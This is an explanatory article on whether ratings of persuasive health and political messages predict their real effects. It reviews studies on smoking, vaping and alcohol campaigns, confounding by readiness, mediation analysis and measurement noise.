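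The researchers compared the ratings with those of a plain public health message, which explained how the virus spreads and advised people to stay home. Many of the 56 messages scored lower than the plain one, including appeals to patriotism and comparisons with war. The highest-rated message, which asked people to repay the sacrifices of health care workers, scored about half a point above the plain one. The researchers chose it and three others for the experiments: messages about hospitals running out of capacity, a 26-year-old on a ventilator, and protecting the vulnerable.

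In the first experiment, in May 2020, 1,627 people saw one of the four winning messages, the plain message or nothing. The outcome was the difference between how often people said they had been taking precautions and how often they intended to in the next week. The plain message and three of the winning messages raised intentions significantly compared with seeing nothing. The fourth winning message, about health care workers, did not. It had been the favourite in the pretests, but its estimated effect was the smallest of the five. None of the winning messages did significantly better than the plain message.

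By late June the official advice had changed, so the researchers rewrote the messages to recommend masks, distancing and handwashing, and tested them on 1,421 people. This time the message about health care workers beat the plain one by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. Two weeks later they repeated that comparison with 568 people, and the health care worker message did 0.8 points worse than the plain one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Averaging the two results, weighted by their precision, gives the health care worker message an advantage of about half a point, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points.

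Pink and colleagues conclude that none of the four top-rated messages consistently outperformed the plain one. That is a disappointing result for someone choosing a message, after two pretests and 56 candidates. But the four messages and the plain one make ten pairs, and in the estimates from the preregistered analyses (those the researchers had committed to in advance), the ratings put six pairs in the right order in May and nine in June. Most of the differences are too small to distinguish from chance, so neither count means much on its own, but they don't suggest that ratings are worthless.

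The weak results may have other causes. In May many states were lifting their stay-at-home orders, so the messages contradicted what people were hearing elsewhere, and by summer most Americans had probably made up their minds about the virus. Ratings might still be useful for rejecting bad messages even if they are poor at picking the best of several good ones, but the experiments could not test this because they left out every message that had scored below the plain one in the pretests.

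## Does a high rating reflect the message or the person?

Smokers who rate anti-smoking advertisements highly are more likely to try to quit later. Defenders of ratings take this as a sign that convincing advertisements help people quit. In 2020 O'Keefe objected that correlations across people cannot rank messages. He also suggested that this correlation arises because smokers who are already close to quitting find the advertisements convincing, and would have tried to quit anyway. Defenders had already considered this possibility in Dillard, Weber and Vail's meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness*, which left open both the direction of cause and effect and the possibility that raters are biased.

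### Two smokers and an advertisement that does nothing

Suppose two smokers watch the same advertisement. One has set a date to quit and bought nicotine patches, while the other enjoys smoking and intends to carry on. The first agrees with the advertisement and rates its persuasiveness 5. The second finds it preachy and rates it 2. Six months later, the first has tried to quit and the second hasn't. The higher rating predicted the attempt to quit, even though both smokers would have done the same without the advertisement.

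The same thing can happen in a large sample. Suppose 100 smokers are ready to quit and 100 are determined to keep smoking. Whatever they watch, 60% of the first group and 10% of the second will try to quit in the next six months. The first group is also more likely to rate the advertisement highly.

| | Rate the advertisement highly | Rate it poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Ready to quit | 70, of whom 42 try to quit | 30, of whom 18 try to quit |
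| Resolute | 30, of whom 3 try to quit | 70, of whom 7 try to quit |
| All smokers | 100, of whom 45 try to quit | 100, of whom 25 try to quit |

Ratings and attempts to quit correlate at 0.21 in this sample, about the same as the 0.20 that the 2020 meta-analysis of longitudinal studies found for quitting behaviour. But 60% of the ready smokers and 10% of the resolute ones try to quit, whether they rated the advertisement high or low. A control group with the same mix of smokers and no advertisement would try to quit at the same rate.

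Following smokers for longer doesn't help, because their readiness came before both the rating and the attempt. To account for readiness, researchers usually ask smokers about their plans and adjust for the answers. In the example, a perfect measure of readiness would make the link between ratings and quitting disappear. But suppose the question about plans misclassifies a fifth of the ready smokers and a fifth of the others. Among the smokers it classes as ready, 55% of those who rated the advertisement highly would try to quit, against 42% of those who rated it poorly. Among the rest, the figures would be 28% and 15%. The adjustment would only shrink the gap from 20 percentage points to about 14, and the remainder would look like an effect of the advertisement.

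Even after the adjustments in Brennan and colleagues' study and in the study of *Tips From Former Smokers*, readiness may therefore still have affected the results a good deal, although nobody knows how much.

### Ratings follow what people already think

There is plenty of evidence that readiness affects ratings. O'Keefe listed more than twenty studies in which people who already agreed with a message, or already did what it recommended, tended to rate it higher. Brennan and colleagues' study of Australian smokers is one of them. In others, daily smokers rated warnings on cigarette packs as less effective than occasional smokers did, and teenagers who owned a tobacco company's promotional item rated anti-smoking advertisements lower.

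The same pattern appears outside tobacco. Safer-sex advertisements got higher ratings from people who used condoms more consistently, and anti-marijuana advertisements got higher ratings from firm non-users than from users. The pattern also appears with messages that encourage a risky habit, since beer advertisements seemed more effective to people who drank more often.

Dillard, in *The effects of prior behavior on judgments of perceived message effectiveness* (2013), had 304 college women each evaluate one of three messages about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical cancer. Women who had already had the vaccine judged the messages' attributes, such as how logical they were, more favourably. Their ratings cannot have caused them to get the vaccine, because they were vaccinated first. A doctor's recommendation of the vaccine made no observable difference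 to the judgments.

Psychologists have two well-known explanations for why people rate a message as more persuasive when they already agree with it. In motivated reasoning, people look harder for faults in an argument when they don't want to accept its conclusion. According to social judgement theory, people judge a message partly by how far its position is from their own, so a position close to theirs seems more reasonable than it is, and a distant one seems less reasonable than it is.

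However, readiness doesn't explain why, in *Efficiently and Effectively Evaluating Public Service Announcements*, smokers who got higher-rated advertisements by chance had stronger intentions to quit.

If O'Keefe is right, a campaign could still use ratings to find out which people are open to change and which will resist it, and then decide whom to target and whether different audiences need different messages. This use of the correlation across people doesn't require the advertisements to have had any effect.

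### Which way does the influence run?

Dillard, Shen and Vail tested the direction of influence in five data sets with 902 people in all, and concluded that perceived effectiveness causes actual effectiveness and not the reverse (*Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?: 17 consistent answers*).

Two of the data sets, with 202 and 204 people, concerned fear appeals, which are messages that try to frighten people into protecting themselves. The researchers measured everything at one time, so they could not see whether ratings or attitudes changed first. They used structural equation analysis to work out what correlations each causal account predicts and check which prediction fits the data better.

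Suppose people who find a message more frightening also rate it higher (a correlation of 0.5), and ratings correlate with attitudes at 0.4. If fear raises ratings and ratings then improve attitudes, fear should correlate with attitudes at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. But if attitudes raise ratings, and fear raises them separately, fear and attitudes should not correlate. A correlation near 0.2 would favour the first explanation.

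The data on fear appeals favoured the view that ratings influence attitudes. Two more studies, with 140 and 237 people and a combined total of 13 public service announcements, also favoured this view.

Researchers can use this kind of analysis to choose between the explanations they include in it, but not to rule out others. For example, a smoker who is ready to quit may be more frightened by a message, rate it higher and have a more favourable attitude to quitting. Readiness would then make all three measures correlate even if none influenced the others.

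The fifth data set is better protected against this problem. It came from an experiment with 119 people and two announcements, in which Dillard, Shen and Vail manipulated perceived effectiveness instead of only recording it. If chance decides which version each person gets, readiness should be about equal in the groups being compared. The results again suggested that ratings influence attitudes.

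Even so, it is hard to change only how effective an advertisement seems. Telling people that doctors had praised an advertisement would probably raise its ratings, for example, but it might also make smoking seem more dangerous. The study is also too small to be good evidence that attitudes don't influence ratings. With 119 people in two equal groups, an experiment has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about half a standard deviation or larger.

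### Five surveys of the same teenagers

Researchers later tested both directions with data from *The Real Cost*, the American campaign against teenage smoking. Interviewers surveyed the same young people five times, about eight months apart, between late 2013 and late 2016. The analysis covered 1,128 who had experimented with cigarettes or might start, and who said at every survey that they remembered seeing at least one of the campaign's advertisements. They rated the advertisements on the six-item scale of Davis and colleagues, and said how far they agreed with eight beliefs the campaign promoted, such as that smoking would damage their teeth or that it would control them.

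The analysis separated each teenager's usual ratings and beliefs from departures from them. If a teenager usually gave the advertisements a 3 but gave this year's a 4, the researchers checked whether that teenager's beliefs about smoking were also stronger than usual eight months later. Comparing teenagers with themselves removes the part of readiness that stays the same over the three years, along with every other fixed difference between teenagers. Those differences did matter, since teenagers who usually gave higher ratings also usually held stronger beliefs (a correlation of 0.31).

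After setting the fixed differences aside, the researchers found that higher ratings than usual predicted stronger beliefs at the next survey, and stronger beliefs than usual predicted higher ratings. In a version with more background controls, which covered 806 of the teenagers and used five-point scales, a one-point rise in ratings predicted a rise of about 0.11 points in beliefs, and a one-point rise in beliefs predicted a rise of about 0.09 points in ratings. The 0.11 estimate only just reached statistical significance.

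This is better evidence of direction than a single survey gives, and it contradicts Dillard, Shen and Vail's conclusion that the influence runs only one way. But the study is observational, and readiness can change in three years. A teenager whose uncle develops lung cancer might rate the advertisements higher at one survey and hold stronger beliefs at the next, even if the advertisements had no effect.

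How often the teenagers had seen the advertisements did not significantly predict their beliefs at any survey. This also casts some doubt on the idea that the advertisements changed their beliefs, since a convincing advertisement would be expected to have more effect after several viewings. The researchers point out that everybody in the analysis had seen some of the campaign and that the sample was fairly small, so the study could easily have missed an effect of exposure.

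They conclude that the campaign is justified in using ratings to pretest its advertisements. The data don't establish this, because the analysis averaged each teenager's ratings over several advertisements and did not test whether the higher-rated ones worked better. But they also argue, reasonably, that a person's existing beliefs should shift all of that person's ratings in roughly the same direction, so the order of the advertisements could still be informative. If ready smokers add half a point to their rating of every advertisement, the half-point cancels out when the same smokers rate two drafts.

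The effect of readiness to quit won't cancel out if it raises one draft's ratings more than another's. Suppose one draft celebrates people who have quit and another explains how to get through the first week without cigarettes. Smokers who are ready to quit might rate the first higher because it praises the decision they have just made, while smokers determined to keep smoking rate both equally. The first would then get the higher average rating in the pretest because of the smokers who least need persuading. A similar problem arises if different people rate the two drafts and one group happens to contain more smokers who are ready to quit, although random assignment and large groups make that unlikely.

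### Why "did this persuade you?" is hard to answer

Some rating questions ask people how a message affects them, such as whether it discourages them from wanting to smoke. To answer accurately, a smoker has to compare how much they want to smoke now with how much they would want to if they had not seen the message. Nobody can observe the second amount. Researchers use control groups to estimate its average, but a rater has to guess their own. Their memory of how they felt before the message is unreliable, because people tend to remember their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were.

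In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) tested how well people can report whether information changed their attitudes. They used ten pieces of political information that most Americans were unlikely to know already. Some people read the information and said whether it made them more or less supportive of a politician or policy. Others took part in a randomised experiment that measured the actual effect. Graham and Coppock analysed Democrats and Republicans separately, which gave 20 comparisons. In 12 of them, the self-reported change was in the opposite direction to the effect measured in the experiment.

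One of the ten was an accusation of sexual harassment against Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota. Among Democrats, 87% said it made them less likely to support Cornish, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. But in the experiment, the accusation reduced Republicans' support by about 2 points on a seven-point scale and had practically no effect on Democrats, probably because few of them would have supported Cornish in the first place.

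Graham and Coppock attribute much of the error to response substitution, in which people answer a different question from the one asked. Democrats who said the accusation had lowered their support may have meant only that they didn't support Cornish. To test this, the researchers let some people state their level of support before asking whether it had changed. This reduced the share who reported any change by 10 percentage points.

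The difference was much larger for some topics. *Errata*, a later list of corrections to the article, includes the figures for a description of the 2017 Trump tax cuts. Of the Republicans who went straight to the question about change, 70% said the description made them more supportive, compared with 30% of those who first stated how much they supported the law. The experiment found small effects that could easily be due to chance.

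The results give little reason to trust people's reports of how their own attitudes changed. But 12 wrong answers out of 20 don't show that people do worse than guessing, since someone tossing a coin would get at least 12 wrong about a quarter of the time. Some of the true effects were also so close to zero that the experiment could have got their direction wrong.

Graham and Coppock recommend splitting the question in two. People first state their attitude, and then say what it would have been if they had not known the information. The difference between the two answers was in the wrong direction in only 3 of the 20 comparisons. The wording can reverse a poll's conclusion. Barari, Coppock and colleagues (2024), in *Did Trump's Indictments Rally His Base?*, studied Trump's indictment over classified documents. Republicans said it had increased their support for him when asked directly, but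 Republican primary voters' answers to the two-part question implied that it had reduced their intention to vote for him by 1.6 percentage points.

The two-part question isn't reliable either. In *Measuring the Effects of Campaign Events*, Gerber, Huber, Lockhart and Walker repeatedly surveyed the same voters before and after a New York jury convicted Trump in May 2024. About 60% of Trump's earlier supporters said the conviction made them much more likely to vote for him. Before the verdict, about 10% had said they would not vote for him after a conviction. But comparing voters' intentions before and after the verdict showed practically no effect, even among that 10%. Those voters had been less consistent supporters for months, so their answers seem to have reflected weak support rather than what would change it.

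Political questions probably exaggerate the problem, because people want to show loyalty to their side. A smoker rating an advertisement has less reason to do that. But response substitution would still produce the pattern in O'Keefe's account. A smoker who has already decided to quit may agree that an advertisement discourages them from wanting to smoke when they mean only that they no longer want to smoke.

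These studies tested whether people know which way their own attitude changed, but a designer choosing between drafts doesn't need to know that. If raters' attitudes to smoking affect their ratings of every draft in the same way, the draft with the larger effect could still get the higher average rating.

### Judging the effect on other people

Questions about other people don't require raters to notice a change in themselves, but they introduce a different bias. People tend to believe that the media influence others more than themselves, which the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named the third-person effect in 1983. The effect is usually strongest for messages that people would be embarrassed to fall for, and it can shrink or reverse for messages that it seems sensible to follow, such as health advice. Asking about other people can therefore produce a different score from asking about the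 rater, and the gap may depend on the kind of message.

Asking readers how well a message would work on other people could rank messages in the wrong order. Suppose a slogan for a higher cigarette tax is so crude that every reader thinks, "That wouldn't work on me, but it would work on most people." The slogan would score well and persuade nobody. A careful argument that slightly moved every reader might score lower if readers doubted that others would follow it.

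The score also depends on which other people the rater imagines, as Dillard and Ye found in *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages*. Naming the audience, for example "smokers your age", can reduce this problem.

Asking people how a message would affect others may still help, because their answers may depend less on their own readiness to change. A smoker who doesn't intend to quit can dismiss an anti-smoking advertisement and still admit that it would work on a friend. But the smoker then has to guess what the friend already thinks and how the friend would react, and few people find out whether such guesses are right.

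## Do questions about personal effect predict better?

Many defenders of ratings think the problem is which questions raters are asked. They argue that asking whether an advertisement is powerful or informative (a message perception) may be a poor way to predict its effect, while asking whether it discourages the rater from smoking (an effects perception) may be a good one. Researchers have asked the same people both kinds of question in two randomised trials, one of cigarette pack labels and one of advertisements against vaping.

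### Building the UNC scale

The UNC scale for adults came from a set of 12 candidate questions, four of which turned out to measure effects perceptions. The developers dropped one of the four, about whether smoking seemed less appealing, because people answered it much as they answered the one about whether smoking seemed unpleasant. They tested the remaining three on 999 adults from an online marketplace and on national samples of 1,692 adults and 869 adolescents.

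The questions did well by the usual standards of questionnaire design. About 20% of the variation in answers to each one was unexplained, compared with 29% to 39% for Davis and colleagues' six message questions, which suggests that people found the personal-effect questions clearer. But at least 55% of each sample gave the top answer to each question, so the scale is better at separating weak messages from decent ones than decent ones from excellent ones.

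Adults in the national sample each rated six messages. About 82% of the variation was shared across a person's answers about all six, and only about 9% was specific to particular messages. The developers took this as a sign that the scale measures the same thing whichever message people rate. It also means that someone who found one warning discouraging tended to find the others discouraging too, though the messages' average ratings could still differ. The developers did not compare the ratings with any change in smoking.

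### Labels on cigarette packs

Baig and colleagues made that comparison using data from the San Francisco trial of warnings about toxic chemicals. They analysed 703 smokers who answered both sets of rating questions at the final visit. They put both kinds of rating into the same statistical model, so each result shows how an outcome varied with one kind of rating among smokers who gave similar answers on the other.

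Smokers who scored one standard deviation higher on message perceptions scored 0.82 standard deviations higher on attention to the labels. Effects perceptions were associated with quitting behaviour, with corresponding figures of 0.36 for putting out a cigarette early, 0.53 for going without one and 0.66 for trying to quit. The figure for message perceptions and trying to quit was −0.35, which, if causal, would mean that convincing warnings made smokers less likely to try.

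Baig and colleagues advise caution about the negative figure, which probably comes from putting two measures that correlate at 0.82 into one model. Working backwards from the two figures gives a correlation with trying to quit of about 0.37 for effects perceptions alone (0.66 − 0.82 × 0.35) and about 0.19 for message perceptions alone (0.82 × 0.66 − 0.35). Both kinds of rating therefore correlated positively with trying to quit, and the correlation was about twice as strong for effects perceptions.

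That is a real advantage, but two details of the trial make it less impressive. First, the ratings and the outcomes overlap. The message scale includes "This message grabbed my attention", and one of the three questions about attention was how much the labels grabbed the smoker's attention, so we would expect a high correlation between the two measures.

The other is that Baig and colleagues found a similar pattern when they analysed the treatment and control groups separately, although some of the links were no longer statistically significant in these smaller samples. The control group's labels had messages such as "Cigarette butts don't biodegrade. Please do not litter." Smokers who said these labels discouraged them from smoking also tended to do more to quit. A request not to litter gives smokers very little reason to quit, so the more likely explanation is that smokers who were ready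 to quit agreed with almost anything unfavourable to smoking.

### Did the highly rated warnings work?

The same trial also tested the effect of choosing messages by their ratings. *Cigarette pack messages about toxic chemicals* (Brewer, Jeong and colleagues, 2018) describes how the three warnings were chosen. Smokers rated 76 candidates in national surveys, focus groups discussed the nine most promising, and respondents to another national survey rated six. The chosen warnings linked formaldehyde to throat cancer, uranium to lung tumours and kidney damage, and arsenic to heart damage.

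The warnings did not raise intentions to quit, the trial's main outcome. Intentions averaged 2.6 on a four-point scale in both groups, and 41.4% of smokers with chemical warnings tried to quit during the three weeks, compared with 41.8% of those with litter messages. But smokers who saw the chemical warnings knew more about the chemicals, and they more often went without a cigarette or put one out early (an average score of 6.6 against 5.6 for the past week).

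This result shows that a message can pass several rounds of rating and still have no detectable effect on its main target. It doesn't show that the ratings chose badly, because nobody tested the 73 rejected messages, which might have done worse. Brewer and colleagues also suggest that plain text on the side of a pack may be too dull to motivate anyone.

Baig and colleagues argue that good effects ratings are necessary but not sufficient for a message to work, so researchers could safely discard any message that lacks them. The trial can't support the claim that good ratings are necessary, because it didn't include chemical warnings that had done badly in the earlier surveys. To test that claim, researchers would have to include some low-rated warnings and see whether they all failed.

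### Three weeks of vaping advertisements

The vaping trial was better designed for studying ratings because it collected them before most of the outcomes. In 2021 researchers recruited 1,514 Americans aged 13 to 17 who had not completely ruled out vaping. One group watched three advertisements from *The Real Cost* about harm to health, another watched three about addiction, and the control group watched three videos of neutral facts, such as how farmers grow the tobacco used for nicotine. The teenagers watched the same three videos, each about 30 seconds long, at three weekly online visits, then answered a final survey a week later.

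The outcome was susceptibility to vaping, the average answer to three questions about whether the teenager might vape soon, might vape in the next year, or would accept an e-cigarette from a best friend. *Impact of Vaping Prevention Advertisements on US Adolescents* reports that the advertisements reduced susceptibility and made attitudes to vaping less favourable. A separate analysis compared the results for the ratings with those for susceptibility. In the table below, *d* is the difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations. The ratings come from the first visit and susceptibility from the last.

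| | Advertisements and control videos | Health advertisements and addiction advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Effects perceptions (1 to 5) | 3.89 and 2.91 (*d* = 0.89) | 3.99 and 3.80 (*d* = 0.21) |
| Message perceptions (1 to 5) | 4.28 and 4.03 (*d* = 0.34) | 4.32 and 4.23 (*d* = 0.14) |
| Susceptibility to vaping (1 to 4) | 2.18 and 2.36 (*d* = −0.17) | 2.16 and 2.21 (*d* = −0.05) |

The teenagers rated the real advertisements higher than the control videos on both kinds of question, and the advertisements did reduce susceptibility. The difference in ratings was much clearer on the effects questions. On the message questions, the control videos, which showed black text about farming and manufacturing, averaged 4.03 out of 5, which suggests that teenagers will call almost any factual video informative. A researcher who wants to screen out messages that are unlikely to work should therefore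 probably use the effects questions.

However, the size of the rating gap is a poor predictor of the size of the effect. The advertisements beat the control videos by 0.89 standard deviations on effects perceptions but by only 0.17 on susceptibility, about a fifth as much.

### Can the questions rank two serious advertisements?

The comparison between the health and addiction advertisements is closer to a real pretest, because a designer rarely has to choose between a professional advertisement and a video about tobacco farming. The teenagers rated the health advertisements higher, but the difference in susceptibility was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.445).

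The trial was too small for this result to count as a failure of the ratings. If a lead in effects perceptions translated into a difference in susceptibility at the same rate as it did between advertisements and control videos, a lead of 0.21 would produce a difference of about 0.04. The trial found a difference of 0.05 in the predicted direction. But an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.04 would require about 9,800 teenagers in each group, and the trial had about 500. Its margin of error was roughly 0.12 either way, so the health advertisements might have been a good deal better than the addiction ones or slightly worse.

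The result therefore doesn't show whether ratings rank serious advertisements correctly. It also doesn't show which kind of question ranks them better, because both kinds put the health advertisements first. Each teenager saw three advertisements, so the trial could not measure the effect of any single one. The researchers acknowledge this and say that studies linking ratings of individual messages to their effects would strengthen the case.

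An earlier experiment was less encouraging. In *Comparison of Message and Effects Perceptions* (Rohde, Noar and colleagues, 2021), 557 young adults saw either advertisements from *The Real Cost* or plainer informational ones from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. *The Real Cost* scored higher on effects perceptions (4.13 against 3.82) and message perceptions (3.82 against 3.29). It also produced stronger beliefs about the risks of vaping, but intentions to vape were nearly identical (1.59 and 1.58).

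Even so, people with higher effects perceptions had lower intentions to vape, while message perceptions had no such link once the analysis included both. The effects questions therefore predicted differences in intentions between people, even though the higher-rated advertisements did not lower intentions in the experiment. Intentions were already low and had little room to fall, but the link between people appeared despite that same limit. Rohde and colleagues nevertheless recommend effects perceptions for pretesting.

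### What a mediation analysis can show

The strongest-sounding result from the vaping trial is that effects perceptions "fully mediated" the advertisements' impact. Researchers use mediation analysis to estimate how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step. They multiply how far the treatment moves that step by how closely the step is associated with the outcome among people who had the same treatment.

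In the vaping trial, this product was −0.30 for effects perceptions. The advertisements' total effect on susceptibility over the last three visits, adjusted for the teenagers' backgrounds, was −0.28. Effects perceptions therefore accounted for 100% of the effect, and message perceptions for 17%.

These shares largely repeat results already given. The advertisements raised effects perceptions about 2.6 times as much as message perceptions (0.89 against 0.34), and effects perceptions predicted susceptibility about 2.2 times as strongly (−0.38 against −0.17). Multiplying the two ratios gives nearly 6, about the ratio of 100% to 17%.

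The second number in the product is a correlation across people. The study randomly assigned who saw the advertisements, but not who found them discouraging. A teenager with no interest in vaping will readily say that an advertisement discourages it, and will also score low on susceptibility a week later. The analysis adjusted for age, gender, race, ethnicity, parents' education and earlier exposure to the campaign, but not for how susceptible each teenager was before the first advertisement. Because the ratings were collected first, later susceptibility cannot have caused them, but earlier susceptibility could have.

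*Message perceptions and effects perceptions as proxies for behavioral impact* (Gottfredson, Noar and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in the pack trial, effects perceptions mediated the impact of the chemical warnings on intentions to quit and on attempts to quit, while message perceptions did not independently mediate any of the seven outcomes. The result for effects perceptions can be misleading, because the warnings had no detectable impact on intentions or attempts.

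Suppose, for example, that the chemical warnings raised effects perceptions by half a standard deviation compared with the litter messages, and that smokers who scored one standard deviation higher were 10 percentage points more likely to try to quit. The warnings' estimated effect through effects perceptions would then be a 5-point increase in attempts. If attempts were equal in the two groups, the estimated effect through everything else would have to be a 5-point decrease. The simpler explanation is that readiness to quit produced the link between ratings and attempts, and that the warnings neither encouraged nor discouraged attempts. It is also possible that they did both in exactly equal measure.

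The researchers who analysed the vaping trial think effects perceptions may only be a proxy for whatever makes an advertisement work, such as its arguments, images and emotional force, rather than a cause of the change. A proxy would still be useful to a designer if advertisements that rate higher also tend to have larger effects. The mediation analysis cannot test this because it pools six advertisements and compares them with three control videos.

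### When the rating nearly repeats the outcome

Baig and colleagues favoured effects questions because they are as specific as the behaviour they are meant to predict. But making a rating more specific also makes it more like the outcome.

One of the ratings in the vaping trial was how much the advertisement "discourages you from vaping", and one of the outcomes was whether the teenager might vape soon. Someone firmly against vaping will find it natural to answer "a great deal" to the first and "definitely not" to the second, whatever effect the advertisement had. The researchers list this overlap among the trial's limitations. The overlap is even clearer in *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements*, which adapted the teenage UNC scale. In one of its effects questions, people completed the sentence "This ad makes me think vaping is…"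 with an answer from "a very bad idea" to "a very good idea". Without the words "This ad makes me think", this is an ordinary question about attitude.

Effects questions may predict better across people because they capture a message's impact or because they capture the rater's existing attitude. Graham and Coppock found that people asked how their attitude changed often report the attitude itself, so the second explanation is hard to dismiss.

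### Drinkers in Australia

Measuring behaviour before the message helps separate the two explanations. *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale* (Jongenelis, Drane and colleagues, 2023) did this with 3,001 Australian drinkers and followed up 1,749 of them three weeks later. Each drinker saw one of three messages: keep count of your drinks, set a limit and stick to it, or it's fine to refuse a drink. They rated the message on four effects questions and two message questions, and reported how often in the previous three weeks they had done what it recommended.

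After adjustment for that earlier behaviour, people who scored one standard deviation higher on effects perceptions followed the advice 0.17 standard deviations more at follow-up. The figure for message perceptions was 0.07, and it fell to 0.04, indistinguishable from zero, when the analysis included both. The most predictive single question was whether the message motivated the drinker to cut down, at 0.20. Effects questions therefore had an advantage outside tobacco too, and the adjustment makes this evidence more convincing than the results from the pack trial.

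However, the message questions were a weak comparison. They asked only whether the message was believable and easy to understand, and nearly everyone can understand "Keep count of your drinks". The study also had no group without a message, and the drinkers' habits hardly changed. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), counting drinks averaged 3.42 at first and 3.44 three weeks later, setting a limit 3.49 and 3.51, and refusing a drink 2.78 and 2.73. The earlier averages include people who later dropped out. The ratings may therefore have distinguished drinkers who were about to become more careful anyway from those who were about to become less careful.

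Newer studies have used effects questions without testing them in this way. *Perceived effectiveness of messages to address cervical cancer screening barriers*, a 2025 experiment with 1,536 people, compared four kinds of message with a control message. The four scored between 3.25 and 3.44 for how much they encouraged screening, while the control scored 2.45. Three of the four scored just under 0.2 points higher than the fourth, a statistically significant difference. The other outcomes were how much people thought they had learned and whether they expected to talk about the messages, so the experiment cannot show whether that difference would bring any more women to a clinic.

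## How much of the weak link is noise?

Researchers test ratings against measured effects, which are only estimates. If an experiment puts two advertisements in the wrong order, ratings that rank them correctly will be counted as wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that one advertisement raises support for a cigarette tax by 3 points and another by 2, and that people's answers have a standard deviation of 15 points. In an experiment with 500 people for each advertisement, the worse one will appear to have the larger effect about 15% of the time. With 100 people for each, this will happen about 32% of the time, so even perfect ratings would seem wrong for about a third of such pairs.

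Defenders of ratings could argue that noise in the measured effects explains why the higher-rated message was more effective in only 58% of O'Keefe's pairs. Whether they are right depends on how noisy those measurements were.

### From a correlation to pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of message pairs that ratings get right. If ratings and effects follow a bell curve, it depends only on *r*, the correlation between them across messages:

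pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

Here arcsin(*r*) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is *r*. This formula gives the earlier figures of 58% for a correlation of 0.25 and 63% for 0.41.

The proof in *Kendall's Tau for Elliptical Distributions* (Lindskog, McNeil and Schmock, 2001) shows where the angle comes from. The ratings of two messages, A and B, are right if the message with the higher rating also has the larger effect. After some rescaling, the difference between their ratings and the difference between their effects give a point on a plane that is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. A has the larger effect in one half of the directions and the higher rating in another half. With no correlation, these halves overlap by 90 degrees. A correlation of 0.25 turns them towards each other by 14.5 degrees, so they overlap by 104.5 degrees. B has both the larger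 effect and the higher rating in another 104.5 degrees, so the ratings are right in 209 degrees out of 360, or for 58% of pairs.

Lindskog and colleagues also prove that the formula holds for a wider family of distributions, including some with more extreme values than a bell curve.

Pairwise accuracy rises slowly with the correlation. It is 67% at a correlation of 0.5 and only 86% at 0.9, because many pairs are almost tied and a small error can reverse their order.

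### How noise shrinks the correlation

Noise in the measured effects pulls the correlation towards zero:

observed *r* = true *r* × √reliability

Reliability here is the share of variation in measured effects that reflects real differences between messages. Dillard, Weber and Vail also corrected for noise in the ratings. This formula doesn't, because a designer has to choose an advertisement using noisy ratings, but the campaign will get that advertisement's true effect.

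If the measured effects had a reliability of 0.3, for example, an observed correlation of 0.25 would mean a true correlation of about 0.46. Ratings that seemed right for 58% of pairs would actually be right for 65%.

Reliability depends on how much the messages differ and how precisely the experiment measures each one:

reliability = true variance between messages / (true variance between messages + squared standard error)

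The standard error is the typical error in a message's measured effect. For ranking messages, it is the standard deviation of people's answers divided by the square root of the number of people who saw the message. Error from a shared control group shifts every message's effect by the same amount, so it cannot change their order.

Suppose the messages' true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, people's answers have a standard deviation of 15 points, and 500 people see each message. The squared standard error is 15² / 500 = 0.45, and the reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.45), or about 0.69. With 100 people per message, the squared standard error rises to 2.25 and the reliability falls to 0.31.

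An unexplained standard deviation of 15 points is optimistic for an experiment that questions people only once. If support for a cigarette tax has a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers can reduce the unexplained standard deviation to 15 by also asking about support before people see the message, provided the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8. Without the earlier question, the reliability with 500 people per message would be 0.44 instead of 0.69.

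### How much real advertisements differ

The true spread between messages is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because doing so requires precise tests of many messages. The best evidence comes from *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, a company that tests advertisements. The experiments covered 617 video advertisements and more than 500,000 people. Each person watched a campaign advertisement or an unrelated public service announcement, then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The researchers had every experiment of this kind in the company's archive, so campaigns could not hide advertisements that failed.

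To separate real differences from noise, Hewitt and colleagues compared the variation in measured effects with the variation expected from chance alone. For instance, if measured effects have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and each has a standard error of 0.67, the total variance is 1.44 and chance accounts for 0.45 of it. The remaining 0.99 implies that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 1 point. When they tested the method on simulated advertisements that were all equally effective, it wrongly detected differences only about 5% of the time, as it should.

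The table gives their estimates for vote choice on a 100-point scale. The last two columns illustrate a hypothetical case with 500 people per advertisement and a standard deviation of 15 points in people's answers. A "perfect rating" puts the advertisements in the order of their true effects, with gaps between ratings proportional to the gaps between effects.

| Elections | Average effect (points) | True spread (points) | Reliability | Apparent accuracy of a perfect rating |
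|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.82 | 86% |
| 2020, other than president | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 69% |
| 2020, president | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 65% |

(The article's text gives the 2018 spread as 1.5, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects to 1.4.)

In a test of the presidential advertisements with 500 people per advertisement, no rating could have an expected score much above 65%, so a score of 58% would be fairly good. Raising the reliability to 0.8 would take about 7,800 people per advertisement, while the actual experiments had an average of 717.

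These estimates are uncertain. The 95% interval for the other 2020 contests runs from 0 to 0.85 points, so those advertisements may all have been equally effective, and then no rating could have predicted which was better. The 2018 reliability estimate is probably too high, because Swayable asked that year's background questions after the advertisement, so the researchers could not use them to reduce the noise. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the reliability would be 0.62.

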